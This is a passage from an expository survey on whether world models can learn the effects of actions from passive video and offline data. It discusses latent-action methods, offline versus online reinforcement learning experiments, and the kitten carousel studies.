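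Yu gives three conditions under which demonstrations contain information about the effects of actions. First, the recorded outcome must be the one the action would produce if somebody chose it deliberately. Second, no unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome. Third, the demonstrator must sometimes take each action the planner will consider, in each situation where the planner will consider it.

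A small example shows what happens when the last condition fails. A demonstrator always takes action A, which earns half a point. Action B earns a full point in one possible world and nothing in another, but the demonstrations are identical in both. A learner that chooses B with probability p falls short of the best possible score by (1 − p)/2 in the world where B is good and by p/2 in the world where it is bad. Its worst-case shortfall is smallest when it chooses between A and B with equal probability, which leaves it a quarter of a point short in either world. If it only imitates the demonstrator, it falls half a point short in the world where B is good. Trying B once would eliminate the shortfall by revealing which world the learner is in.

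Yu's definitions don't require the learner to try B itself. The successful learner receives the result of the trial as extra data, which could have come from a person, another robot or an accident. The other theorems about what can be learned from interventions don't require the learner to act either. They start from probabilities under do(X = x), which are the same whether the learner or somebody else set X, and whether they did it out of curiosity, for a reward or by tossing a coin.

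Observations without interventions therefore determine the effects of actions only if the learner also has causal assumptions. This result concerns what the data and assumptions contain, so it gives no reason to think that the learner must do the intervening or have goals. Most of these theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't settle whether a learner that chose its own interventions could learn the same things from far fewer trials.

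## Recovering actions from video that does not record them

Most video has no recorded actions, so a world model that needs them can't learn from it. But an action can often be inferred from what the video shows. If Ana's photographs were sharp enough to show the soil, she could tell from dark soil in the morning which pots her neighbour had watered, even without the diary. Researchers have built world models that use such clues. A program infers a code, called a latent action, from two successive frames, and the model uses this code in place of the unrecorded action.

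### How the codes arise

The recipe that most later systems follow comes from Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*. Their system, LAPO, trains two networks together on nothing but video frames o₁, o₂ and so on:

1. The inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a code, zₜ = I(oₜ, oₜ₊₁).
2. The forward model takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame, ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ, zₜ).
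3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖², the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

The inverse model's input includes the frame that the forward model has to predict, so the inverse model could copy that whole frame into the code. To prevent this, designers keep the code small, for example by allowing only a short list of values. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so a small code is most useful if it describes what changed. In a simple video game, most changes result from the button the player pressed.

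A code may correspond to "jump", but nothing in the video connects it to a button. A final step therefore uses a small set of frames with recorded actions to translate between codes and controls. LAPO translates from codes to controls because its purpose is to imitate players. A world model keeps the forward model and needs the opposite translation, from controls to codes.

Schmidt and Jiang tried this on 16 simple games, using about 8 million frames of expert play. In many of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for translating codes into actions, LAPO played as well as a program that had learned from scratch by trial and error for 4 million steps. The codes were messier in games where the view scrolls with the character, because the code also has to describe the parts of the level that come into view, which the forward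 model can't get from any other source.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. The model had 11 billion parameters and used eight codes. A person could give it a picture, even a sketch, and play by choosing a number from one to eight for each frame. Players didn't know at first what each number did, but its effect stayed the same across pictures, so they could learn the numbers like the buttons on a new controller. The researchers also used Genie's codes to imitate an expert at CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in the training video. The resulting imitator needed 200 labelled samples to match one that had the expert's actions from the start. Genie ran at about one frame per second, whereas a successor, Genie 3, generates 24 per second, according to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026).

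*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applied the method to robots. Its system, LAPA, starts with a model that already handles images and text, and trains it to predict codes from video. It then fine-tunes the model on a small set of robot recordings so that it outputs movements of the robot's hand. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, note that LAPA outperformed a robot model pretrained on recorded robot actions, even when LAPA's pretraining video showed only human hands.

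### Latent actions from YouTube

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, used varied YouTube video, in which people dance and cars drive into the shot. Such video is less tidy than footage of platform games or tabletop robots. The researchers kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained an inverse model and a forward model on its representations. Each action code consisted of 128 numbers, and they limited how much information each code could carry by adding noise or by pushing most of the numbers towards zero. They also tried a fixed list of codes, like Genie's but with up to 32,768 entries. With the list, the model's prediction showed a man walking into a room only as a blob.

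To check whether the codes just copied the next frame, the researchers joined the start of one video to the end of another. If the codes copied frames, the model would have predicted the jump as well as any other transition, but its error at least doubled. The researchers also took the codes from a video of a man moving left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. The ball stopped and then moved left. In a scene with two people, only the person closest to the man's position in the original video started to walk. The codes seem to represent "whatever is here moves left", with "here" and "left" relative to the camera, because the camera is the only thing these videos have in common.

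The researchers then used the world model, which had learned without any recorded actions, to plan movements of a Franka arm. For this they needed a small extra network, the controller, which they trained on DROID's recorded actions to turn an arm movement into a code. The controller also needed the current picture, because the same movement looks different from different camera positions.

| World model | Recorded actions in its training | Planning error |
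|---|---|---|
| Latent actions, YouTube video only | None | 0.10 m |
| Latent actions, training video includes DROID | None | 0.06 m |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | 0.15 m |
| Best comparable model | Yes | 0.05 m |

The error is the distance between the total movement the planner chose over three steps and the total movement in the recording. No robot carried out the plans, and the task involved only reaching, so the test did not measure grasping. Even so, the result is a good counterexample to the claim that a world model can learn the effects of actions only from data that record those actions.

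The controller trained on 3,000 batches of 256 two-second clips, or about 430 hours of labelled video counting repeats. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few labels are enough, or whether the method could work with fewer than V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours. Adding more YouTube video didn't clearly improve planning, but training for longer did.

### The flickering screen

The method can fail when something other than the actor changes the video. Suppose the code is a single bit, and a camera films a robot arm that moves left or right at random. A screen behind the arm shows one of two pictures, also at random. The arm's direction determines the colour of 200 black-or-white pixels, and the picture determines the colour of another 2,000.

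When the forward model's inputs leave a pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the model's best prediction is grey (0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25.

| What the bit records | Error from the arm | Error from the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's direction | 0 | 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 | 500 |
| The picture on the screen | 200 × 0.25 = 50 | 0 | 50 |

Training will use the bit for the screen. Anyone who then tries to steer the arm with the code will change the picture behind it instead. A second bit would make room for both, but finding out which bit encoded the arm's movement would require labels, and many other things change in ordinary video. If the two pictures strictly alternated, the forward model could predict the next picture from the current one, leaving the bit free for the arm.

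Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, proved a general version of this for a simplified system in which both networks are linear. They write the next frame as

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change that the actor causes and ε is every other change. If neither depends on the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The code captures the largest variations first, whatever their cause. In simulations, it captured the actor's effects first when those of other agents were half as large, and the other agents' effects first when they were twice as large. Sensor noise did little harm, because it is spread evenly over all directions and so doesn't change which ones vary most.

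More data wouldn't remove the problem. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved, again for linear networks, that the code with the lowest error always contains some of the irrelevant change, because the forward model has to reproduce that change and can get it only through the code. They showed that this also happens in LAPA, using pairs of videos in which robots with different bodies make the same movement. They gave the inverse model the current frame from one video and the next frame from the other. The forward model then drew something much closer to the second robot than to the first robot in its new position, which is what it would have drawn if the code had held only the movement.

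This seems to conflict with Garrido and colleagues' finding that their codes didn't copy frames. The results probably differ because LAPA predicts pixels, while Garrido and colleagues' model predicts V-JEPA 2's representations, which leave out much of the detail. Lee and colleagues' analysis also suggests this, since it implies that an encoder less sensitive to the background would put less of it into the code.

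### What a few labels change

Nikulin and colleagues measured how much distractions harm LAPO's performance. They made 5,000 recordings of each of four simulated bodies, including a humanoid, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colours. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than a program that ignored the unlabelled video and imitated only the few labelled recordings.

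They then redesigned the system to predict representations instead of pixels, and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 to leave room for the action alongside everything else. By their measure, the true actions could be read from the new codes eight times better. Yet the resulting behaviour was only about twice as good, barely better than imitation without the video.

Using the labels earlier made a much larger difference. The usual method uses them only for the final translation, but Nikulin and colleagues used them while the codes were still forming, by also training the codes to predict the true actions. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the average score rose 4.2-fold to 0.44, where 1 is the score of an imitation program trained with every action labelled. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labels for 1% were enough to make the code follow the actor instead of the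 other agents.

A few labels can help a lot because they show which changes matter. The label for "left" is the same whatever is on the screen, so a code that predicts it well has to be similar across different screens. Lee and colleagues proved this for the linear case and showed that other signals can serve the same purpose. These include a second view of the same movement and optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moved, which a program can compute without recorded actions. Such signals might replace some labels, though a background video of a moving train would presumably mislead optical flow too.

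Labels helped less when they came from a body that was not in the training video. Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth, and the result was no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. This is worrying for efforts to train robots on videos of people. LAPA's success with human hands is more encouraging, but its videos had much less going on in the background.

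### A correct code for a biased choice

Even if researchers solve all of these problems and the code tracks exactly what the actor did, it is no better than a written record of the same actions. If Ana works out from the soil which pots her neighbour watered, she has only reconstructed the neighbour's first diary, including its bias towards ill plants.

A few numbers show how large the error could be with robot operators who close the gripper mostly when a cup is already in place. Say the cup is between the fingers half the time, which the operator can see but the camera doesn't show. The operator closes the gripper 90% of the time when the cup is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. The gripper closes on half of all occasions, and on 45% of all occasions it closes with the cup in place. So even with a perfect code for "close",

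P(hold | close) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%, but P(hold | do(close)) = 50%.

Zhu points out that a forward model, an inverse model and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) are different conditional distributions of the same joint distribution over actions and observations. In this example, that distribution describes what operators did. A learner could get all three exactly right and still expect to hold the cup 90% of the time.

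Latent actions can also add a bias. The inverse model infers the code from the result, so "closed and caught the cup" may get a different code from "closed and missed". Schmidt and Jiang acknowledge that their codes describe an action's visible effects rather than the action itself. A planner that searches over such codes could pick "closed and caught" as if it could choose to succeed. A controller like Garrido and colleagues' should reduce this bias because it must give one code to the command to close, whatever the outcome.

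There are conditions under which the codes provably match the true actions. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, considers a finite list of actions in a world without randomness. He proves that a version of LAPO's training recovers the actions, except for their names, if:

- the result of each action varies smoothly with the situation;
- different actions always have different visible effects;
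- the situations in which the actor takes a given action form one connected region;
- for any two actions, there are situations in which the actor might take either.

The last condition fails if the actor is too predictable. If Ana's neighbour watered every drooping plant and no others, the evening photograph would be enough to predict the next morning. The forward model could then make its prediction without the code, which might contain nothing about watering. Zhang and colleagues found that the code in their linear system held less information about the action when the actor's choices followed more closely from the current frame. They suggest that recordings of experts may not be enough and that training may need more exploratory behaviour.

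So latent actions are easiest to recover when the actor's choices look random in the video. A choice can look random because the neighbour tossed a coin, or because the neighbour noticed something the video doesn't show. The code captures the choice equally well in both cases, but it gives the right effect of watering only if the neighbour tossed a coin. If the video looks the same either way, a learner can't tell from it which case it was. Theoretical work on latent actions mostly doesn't address this problem. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that the actor's choices don't depend on the irrelevant parts of the scene.

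### How few recorded actions are enough?

A model can learn to predict video from latent actions, or codes, without any recorded actions, as Genie and the YouTube model did. Connecting these codes to a real body requires some recorded actions. In Lachapelle's ideal case, only the names of the actions are missing, so one labelled example of each would be enough. Genie's eight codes would then need about eight examples, but the researchers used 200, even for a simple game. When the video contained distractions, using 2.5% of the labels recovered less than half of the full performance. *LAFP* (2026) summarises several studies in which labels for around 10% of the data significantly improved imitation.

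These percentages refer to labels, not the amount of video. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) tests a setting with 10% of the robot demonstrations, but its latent action model had already learned from the video of all of them and from 921 hours of video of people handling things. A robot with only a tenth of the video might do considerably worse.

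Research in 2026 has mainly changed how systems produce the codes, and has done less to remove the need for labels. *CLAW* (2026) trains the inverse model and the world model together, with continuous codes. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), the world model extracts the code without a separate network. *OneLA* (2026) uses one set of codes for driving, robotics, games and navigation, and trains its world model on labelled and unlabelled video together. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) learns latent actions from videos of people, but still has to adapt to the particular robot afterwards.

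For controlling a robot, video of other bodies alone can't eliminate the need for action labels, because it doesn't show which motor command moves which joint. The robot's technical specifications might supply that link, or the robot could try a few commands and record what happened. Training the world model with no action labels is a realistic aim, but the count has to include labels that researchers use while developing the system. Nikulin and colleagues, for instance, chose their system's settings by checking the codes against the true actions, and they admit that practical projects usually can't do this.

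A convincing test would start with ordinary, cluttered video and use no recorded actions for either training or choosing settings. An experimenter would then film an action, use the inverse model to turn it into a code, and have the world model predict what the same action would do in a new scene. If the predictions were as good as those of a model trained on the same video with every action labelled, recorded actions would be unnecessary for learning the world model. Models related to the YouTube model came within a centimetre of this for reaching, where little happens in the background and hidden causes matter little. To check for confounding as well, the experimenter would have to choose at random when to carry out the action and compare the predictions with what happened.

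## Whether it matters who chose the data

Even a perfect record of actions reflects the choices of whoever took them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tested whether a learner does better when it chooses the actions itself.

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of what its actions lead to and how much reward they bring, then uses the model to choose actions. It may plan each move with the model or train a policy on experience the model generates. Model-free methods learn directly how valuable each action is. Either kind of program can learn online, by acting and adding the results to its data, or offline, from a fixed set of recordings. An offline learner is passive, so comparing it with an online learner directly tests the claim that a learner must choose its own actions.

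### The actions that hardly anyone tried

Suppose a policy collects a dataset by visiting the same situation 10,000 times, and it takes a certain action on 1% of those visits, giving 100 samples of that action. If it had split its visits evenly between two actions, there would be 5,000 samples of each. For an outcome with a probability of one half, the standard error (the typical error in an estimate) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.05 for 100 samples and 0.007 for 5,000.

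Planning can magnify an error of five percentage points. Suppose the recorded policy took one familiar action on 80% of visits and each of 20 others on 1%. The familiar action succeeds 55% of the time and the others 50%. Some of the 20 estimates will be too high by chance, and the highest will average about 59%. A planner that relies on these estimates will choose one of the worse actions more than nine times in ten.

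An online learner would soon correct this mistake, because it would try the action and see it fail half the time, but an offline learner can't run that test. Ten times as much data would mostly fix the mistake in this example, since each rare action would then have 1,000 samples, but it wouldn't help with an action the policy never took.

### Planning with pessimism

One response is to make the planner distrust predictions that rest on little data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r for taking action a in state s with

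r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. They train several networks on the same data, each of which predicts the next state and how far off that prediction might be. The largest of these margins serves as u. If u were never smaller than the true error, and λ were large enough, a policy's penalised score would never exceed its real one on average. In practice u is a rough guide without that guarantee.

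In the example above, a penalty of two standard errors would lower the estimate for the luckiest rare action from 59% to 49% and the estimate for the familiar one from 55% to 54%, so the planner would correctly choose the familiar one.

A pessimistic planner can still produce behavior that is absent from its data. Yu, Thomas and their colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run to train a policy that would also jump as high as possible. The best recording scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO, their pessimistic method, scored 4,017, and a similar method without the penalty scored 2,971. On a task where a simulated ant had to run at an angle, the best recording scored 2,312, MOPO scored 2,531, and the method without the penalty scored only 14.

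*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four models and ends the simulated episode in a heavily penalised "halt" state wherever they disagree by more than a set amount. Without this safeguard, planning worked fairly well at first, but on several tasks performance fell after a few hundred policy updates, apparently because the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

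Pessimism prevents mistakes but doesn't make up for missing data. If one of the rare actions really succeeded 60% of the time, its penalised estimate would typically be about 50%, and the planner would reject it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable in the worst case. If the best policy depends on actions that are missing from the data, there are problems on which every offline method falls short.

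### Two networks, one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of choosing one's own actions. They modelled their design on a 1963 study in which two kittens saw the same things but only one controlled how both moved.

The "tandem" consists of two networks that learn to play Atari video games. Each network estimates the score that each available action is likely to lead to. The active network plays, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The passive network never plays during training, but it trains on the same batches of recorded play as the active network, in the same order. The networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights.

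Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for its partner to learn from. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations, on average.

For example, suppose going left is worth 10 points and going right is worth 8. The active network nearly always goes left, so the passive network has little data about going right and wrongly estimates its value at 11. When the passive network plays, it goes right. If the active network had made the same mistake, it would have gone right, scored 8 and corrected its estimate.

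The researchers then varied the set-up to find the cause. One possible cause was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimates of later values as training targets, so its errors can compound.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| Both networks get identical training targets | The gap shrinks only a little |
| The active network acts randomly more often | It does substantially better relative to the active network |
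| It can draw on a larger store of past play | It declines more slowly but still ends up far behind |
| It trains more on the same data | It does worse |
| It starts as an exact copy of a trained active network, which goes on playing but stops learning | Its play collapses in all but the easiest games |
| It starts as such a copy and learns from actual scores, without bootstrapping | Its play still collapses, although its estimates for the recorded actions are good |
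| It learns the active network's values for every action, including those not taken | The gap shrinks greatly, and in some games disappears |
| 10–20% of its training data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its training data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of data that hardly cover some actions and the network's wrong estimates for those actions. They conclude that at least a moderate amount of the learner's own experience is "for the most part *necessary*" for learning to act.

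The study's own controls suggest a weaker conclusion. Without acting, the passive network improved when its partner tried more actions, and improved greatly when it was given values for actions its partner hadn't taken. The passive network lacked information about the actions it overvalued, and its own play was an especially good source of that information because it included those actions.

The experiment also tests model-free networks, which are the wrong kind of learner for the question about world models. They could fail to choose good actions even if a model trained on the same data would predict the next screen well.

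### The same test with a world model

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem test with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy entirely inside it. They used 31 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. One offline agent received the active agent's training batches in their original order, and another had all of the active agent's data from the start. Both tended to do worse than the active agent, although the one with all the data sometimes learned faster at first.

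In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. A typical place along its final route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for the two offline agents' routes. The policies the offline agents had developed inside their world models led them into places the data barely covered. The models predicted badly there, so the agents chose worse actions and ended up in even less familiar places.

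The offline agents' world models made larger errors during these tests, but they weren't necessarily worse overall. Each model was tested on the situations its own agent got into, so the offline models had harder predictions to make. In another test, the researchers gave the offline agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. The offline agents still did worse, to varying degrees, so their policies were part of the problem.

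Adding data from an agent that explored for its own sake reduced the problem, whereas recordings of experts alone weren't enough. Letting an offline agent collect some of its own data also helped. An agent that collected more data when needed matched the active agent's performance with new data equal to only 6% of its original dataset.

### Why it helps to test the current policy

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already explained this kind of failure mathematically. Suppose a program fits a model to one fixed batch of data and derives a policy from it. They prove that, compared with any rival policy, the extra cost of using the learned policy is at most

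planning error + ½ (c_learned + c_rival) × H × ε

Here ε is the model's average prediction error on the kind of data it trained on, and H is larger for longer tasks. The two c terms measure how poorly the data cover what each policy does. If a policy spends 20% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the data, its c is at least 200.

A large c_rival is unavoidable, because no one can expect to match a policy that mostly visits states with little data. The c_learned term is a bigger problem, because nobody knows in advance where the learned policy will go. If the model underestimates the cost of a poorly sampled region, the policy will go there.

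Ross and Bagnell remove this term by collecting data in rounds. Half of each round's new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights. After each round, the program refits the model to all the data so far and derives a new policy. If some available model fits the combined data well, at least one of the resulting policies will perform well compared with any other policy that the exploration data cover.

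They tested the method on a simulated helicopter. In the hovering task, training on a fixed batch worked with only one of three data sources, and which one depended on whether the controls had a delay. The repeated method worked with all three. An earlier method used an expert's flights in the first round and only the learner's own flights afterwards. It improved at first and then stalled, so the learner's own data weren't enough by themselves either.

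Collecting data under the current policy also helps when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. The helicopter's model was linear, and the new data made it accurate where the policy flew. Data with perfect coverage would have spread the model's limited accuracy over situations that never came up. Larger networks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because a model of the whole world will always be simpler than the world itself.

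None of this requires the learner to decide what it needs to know. The policy in these experiments is optimized to fly well, and the procedure determines when to collect data and how much. Ross and Bagnell describe their method as a formal version of what control engineers already do by hand, which is to build a controller, test it, and gather more data where it performs badly.

### Exploration by another agent

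If poor coverage is the main problem, a learner should do well with broad data that someone else has collected. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this with a procedure called ExORL:

1. An exploring agent acts in a simulated environment for a million steps without any reward for a task. Depending on the method, it might seek out states that it predicts badly or has rarely seen.
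2. The researchers choose a task and calculate the reward that each recorded step would have earned.
3. A separate learner trains on these recordings and never acts until its final test.

With exploratory data, TD3, an ordinary model-free method with no protection against gaps in the data, usually did better than three methods designed for offline learning. In the Walker environment, where a two-legged body has to stand, walk, run or flip, TD3 scored 106% higher on average with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had been learning to stand. On new tasks, a mixture with 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well as exploratory data alone.

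Broad data can be hard to get. With a simulated cheetah, no exploring agent collected enough data on fast movement for learning to run well. With a robot arm, random movements produced better data than the exploration methods, which spent too much time moving the arm outside its workspace. But random movements can work poorly for walking, because a body that keeps falling over produces little data about it. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from a random policy, it scored 1,001 with a simulated ant, against 3,663 with data from a partly trained one.

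ExORL is good evidence that an agent can learn from data that a different agent collected. The exploring agents chose their own actions, and some used what they had learned so far to do so. But they sought novelty or variety, and none had the learner's eventual task as a goal.

### Diamonds from recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested a passively trained world model on a much longer task. The agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with no items in a random world. This involves gathering wood, making a series of tools and digging for ore, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

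The data were 2,541 hours of video of contractors playing the game, with every mouse and keyboard action recorded. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to predict what players would do and when they would complete each of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practised these tasks by reinforcement learning inside its world model. It never played the real game during training.

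In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 image-and-language model and was trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the world model helped most with the harder steps.

The low success rate of 0.7% understates the quality of the world model, which was accurate enough for a person to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The best earlier model was accurate enough for five.

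Dreamer 4 also had safeguards against the problems that made the passive networks fail in the Atari games. Its training penalised the policy for straying too far from what the recorded players would do. The researchers also selected extra clips of players succeeding at tasks, but didn't train the world model's predictions on them because that would have made the predictions too optimistic.

In the diamond experiment, all 2,541 hours of video had recorded actions. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues removed most of the action records from the same video, then measured how well the model predicted the effects of actions. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained with no recorded actions, and 100% is the accuracy of a model trained with all of them.

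| Video with recorded actions | Share of all video | Accuracy by two measures of image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.4% | 53% and 75% |
| 100 hours | 4% | 85% and 100% |

When only the video from the game's ordinary world had action records, the model still reached 76% and 80% in two other worlds with very different scenery. These results concern prediction, and the researchers don't report whether an agent trained in such a model could find diamonds.

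An agent can also find diamonds without any human recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found them within 100 million steps of its own play. This success rate isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%, because it counts agents that found a diamond at any point during training. The contractors contributed knowledge of how to make tools and where to dig, which DreamerV3 had to discover for itself. Both models therefore learned from play by someone with goals, though for Dreamer 4 that was the contractors rather than the learner.

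### Could somebody else supply the same data?

A learner that acts for itself gets better coverage, can correct its own errors, and learns more from a given number of trials. Another party can supply some of these benefits more fully than others.

Coverage is the easiest to supply, at least where people know what is missing. *OnlineWM* (2026) gives the example of a video-game model that fails to respond properly to a "look up" command because the players in its data rarely looked up while walking. To fix this, its training procedure draws new samples from a simulator, choosing ones that are unfamiliar to the model but not too hard to learn from. A person who noticed the gap could also fill it by recording an hour of walking and looking up.

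*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) argues that a model and its data are largely separable. It selects data by how much influence the actions have rather than by the model's curiosity, and contrasts this with a method by Hansen and Wang that collects data where the model's predictions are unstable. If data chosen without reference to the model work as well, that would be strong evidence that an agent doesn't need to choose its own actions to learn a good world model.

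Gaps in a dataset are hardest to fill when nobody has thought of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare faults and dangerous failures may never appear in a fixed dataset. A learner that chooses its own actions might encounter them, but it might also miss them or even cause them.

Correcting errors depends more on the learner, because different learners make different mistakes even with the same data, as the two Atari networks did. This is the best support for Silver and Sutton's view that a machine must act for itself. But a test engineer can run the learner's policy and add its failures to the next dataset, without the learner choosing what to test or caring about the result. Bengio's proposal allows something similar with the failures of an earlier Predictor.

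A predictor that only answers questions has no policy of its own, so it can't lead itself into unfamiliar situations. But when somebody uses its answers to plan, the plans can lead to situations that are unfamiliar to it. For Bengio's Predictor, developers would therefore have to test the plans that people or scaffolds derive from its answers, as well as its performance on held-out records.

Efficiency depends on using earlier results to choose the next trial. Suppose a gripper holds a cup only if its force reaches an unknown threshold, which could be any of 1,024 values. Testing the middle value and halving the remaining range after each result will find the threshold in 10 trials. A schedule written in advance needs 1,023 trials to be sure of finding it. But anyone who has the results can do the halving, and so can a few lines of code.

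In harder problems, choosing the trials also requires knowing which of the model's predictions are uncertain. A separate program can often work this out, for example by comparing the predictions of several models, as MOReL does. But it can't easily keep up with a robot that makes many decisions a second, because sending it every choice would take more time than it saved. In that setting it is faster to let the learner choose, though this practical advantage doesn't mean that a different learner would learn less from the same data.

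## Self-generated movement in young animals and infants

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the kitten study that inspired the Atari experiment. Noë and others who think perception depends on movement have cited it ever since as evidence that a learner has to move for itself.

### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Most lived in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old and strong enough to walk in a harness. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls and the rest in the dark. In the drum, one kitten walked at one end of a bar that turned on a central post, and its partner rode in a small box at the other end. A linkage copied the walking kitten's turns to the box, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way.

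After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens behaved normally. They blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table. In the "visual cliff" test, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, they stepped down on the shallow side every time. The carried kittens chose the two sides about equally often and didn't stretch out their paws, although their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running about in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the tests too.

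The carried kitten saw the same things as the walking kitten and could feel the box turn, but the commands that caused the movement came from the walking kitten's brain. The walking kitten's brain has access to the commands it sends to its legs, so it can learn that a step forward makes the stripes slide back.

| Learner | Sees what happens | Has a record of the action | Chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
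| Walking kitten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carried kitten | Yes | No | No |
| Passive Atari network | Yes | Yes | No |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | Yes | No |

So the carousel took away both recorded actions and self-chosen actions. The loss of either could explain the carried kitten's failure, but only the loss of self-chosen actions would support the claim that a learner must choose for itself.

Held's experiments on people come closer to separating the two. He gave adults prism glasses that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held then let people drive the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt, even though they chose where to go. They seemed to need the link between walking and what they saw. But several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and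 some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't essential.

### Movement, skill or attention?

The carried kittens may have seen the drop without knowing how to use what they saw to guide their feet. In 1970 Hein and his colleagues tested kittens that had alternated between walking with one eye open and being carried with the other open. The kittens avoided the deep side when they used the eye that had been open during walking, but not when they used the other eye.

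That rules out the idea that riding makes a kitten timid or clumsy in general, because both eyes belonged to the same kitten. The kittens seem to have learned to guide their steps using one eye, which is closer to a skill than to a model of the world. If they had learned a general fact about drops, they could have used it with either eye. However, they may never have learned to see depth with the eye they used while riding, and a test that relies on stepping can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, kittens that have been deprived of sight acquire sharp vision and visually guided movement at very different rates, so seeing and steering are at least partly separate.

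The skills are also separate from one another. Kittens that grew up unable to see their paws could use their eyes to guide their walking but not to reach accurately. In a later progress report, Hein added that kittens can't learn visually guided reaching until they have learned visually guided walking.

Another explanation is that kittens with nothing to do stop paying attention. Richard Walk, Jane Shepherd and David Miller tested this in 1988, after other researchers had found the carousel result hard to repeat. Some kittens couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could move by lifting their heads. Both groups later told the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with less to interest them did not. The toy-car kittens are evidence against Held and Hein because they learned to avoid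 the drop without moving themselves through the scene, whereas the go-cart kittens controlled their own movement.

They could still move their heads and eyes, and attention is hard to separate from movement in young animals. *The Integration of Body Movement and Attention in Young Infants* reports that in one- and three-month-old babies, a burst of body movement comes just before each spontaneous shift of gaze. So a baby that can't move may also look around less.

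Some animals need very little experience of either kind. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, no chick, lamb or kid crossed to the deep side, and those placed there froze. Kittens that spent their first 27 days in the dark showed no preference for the shallow side, but caught up after about a week of light. Evolution can evidently give some animals what a kitten has to learn, and an artificial learner might get it from other data.

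### Crawling and wariness of heights

Human infants take much longer to start avoiding drops. *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, a 2013 review, describes a period after infants start to crawl when they would go straight over the edge of a bed or staircase if their mothers weren't watching. They can see the drop long before this. Joseph Campos and his colleagues reported in 1970 that the hearts of babies about two months old beat more slowly, a sign of interest, over the deep side of a visual cliff than over the shallow side.

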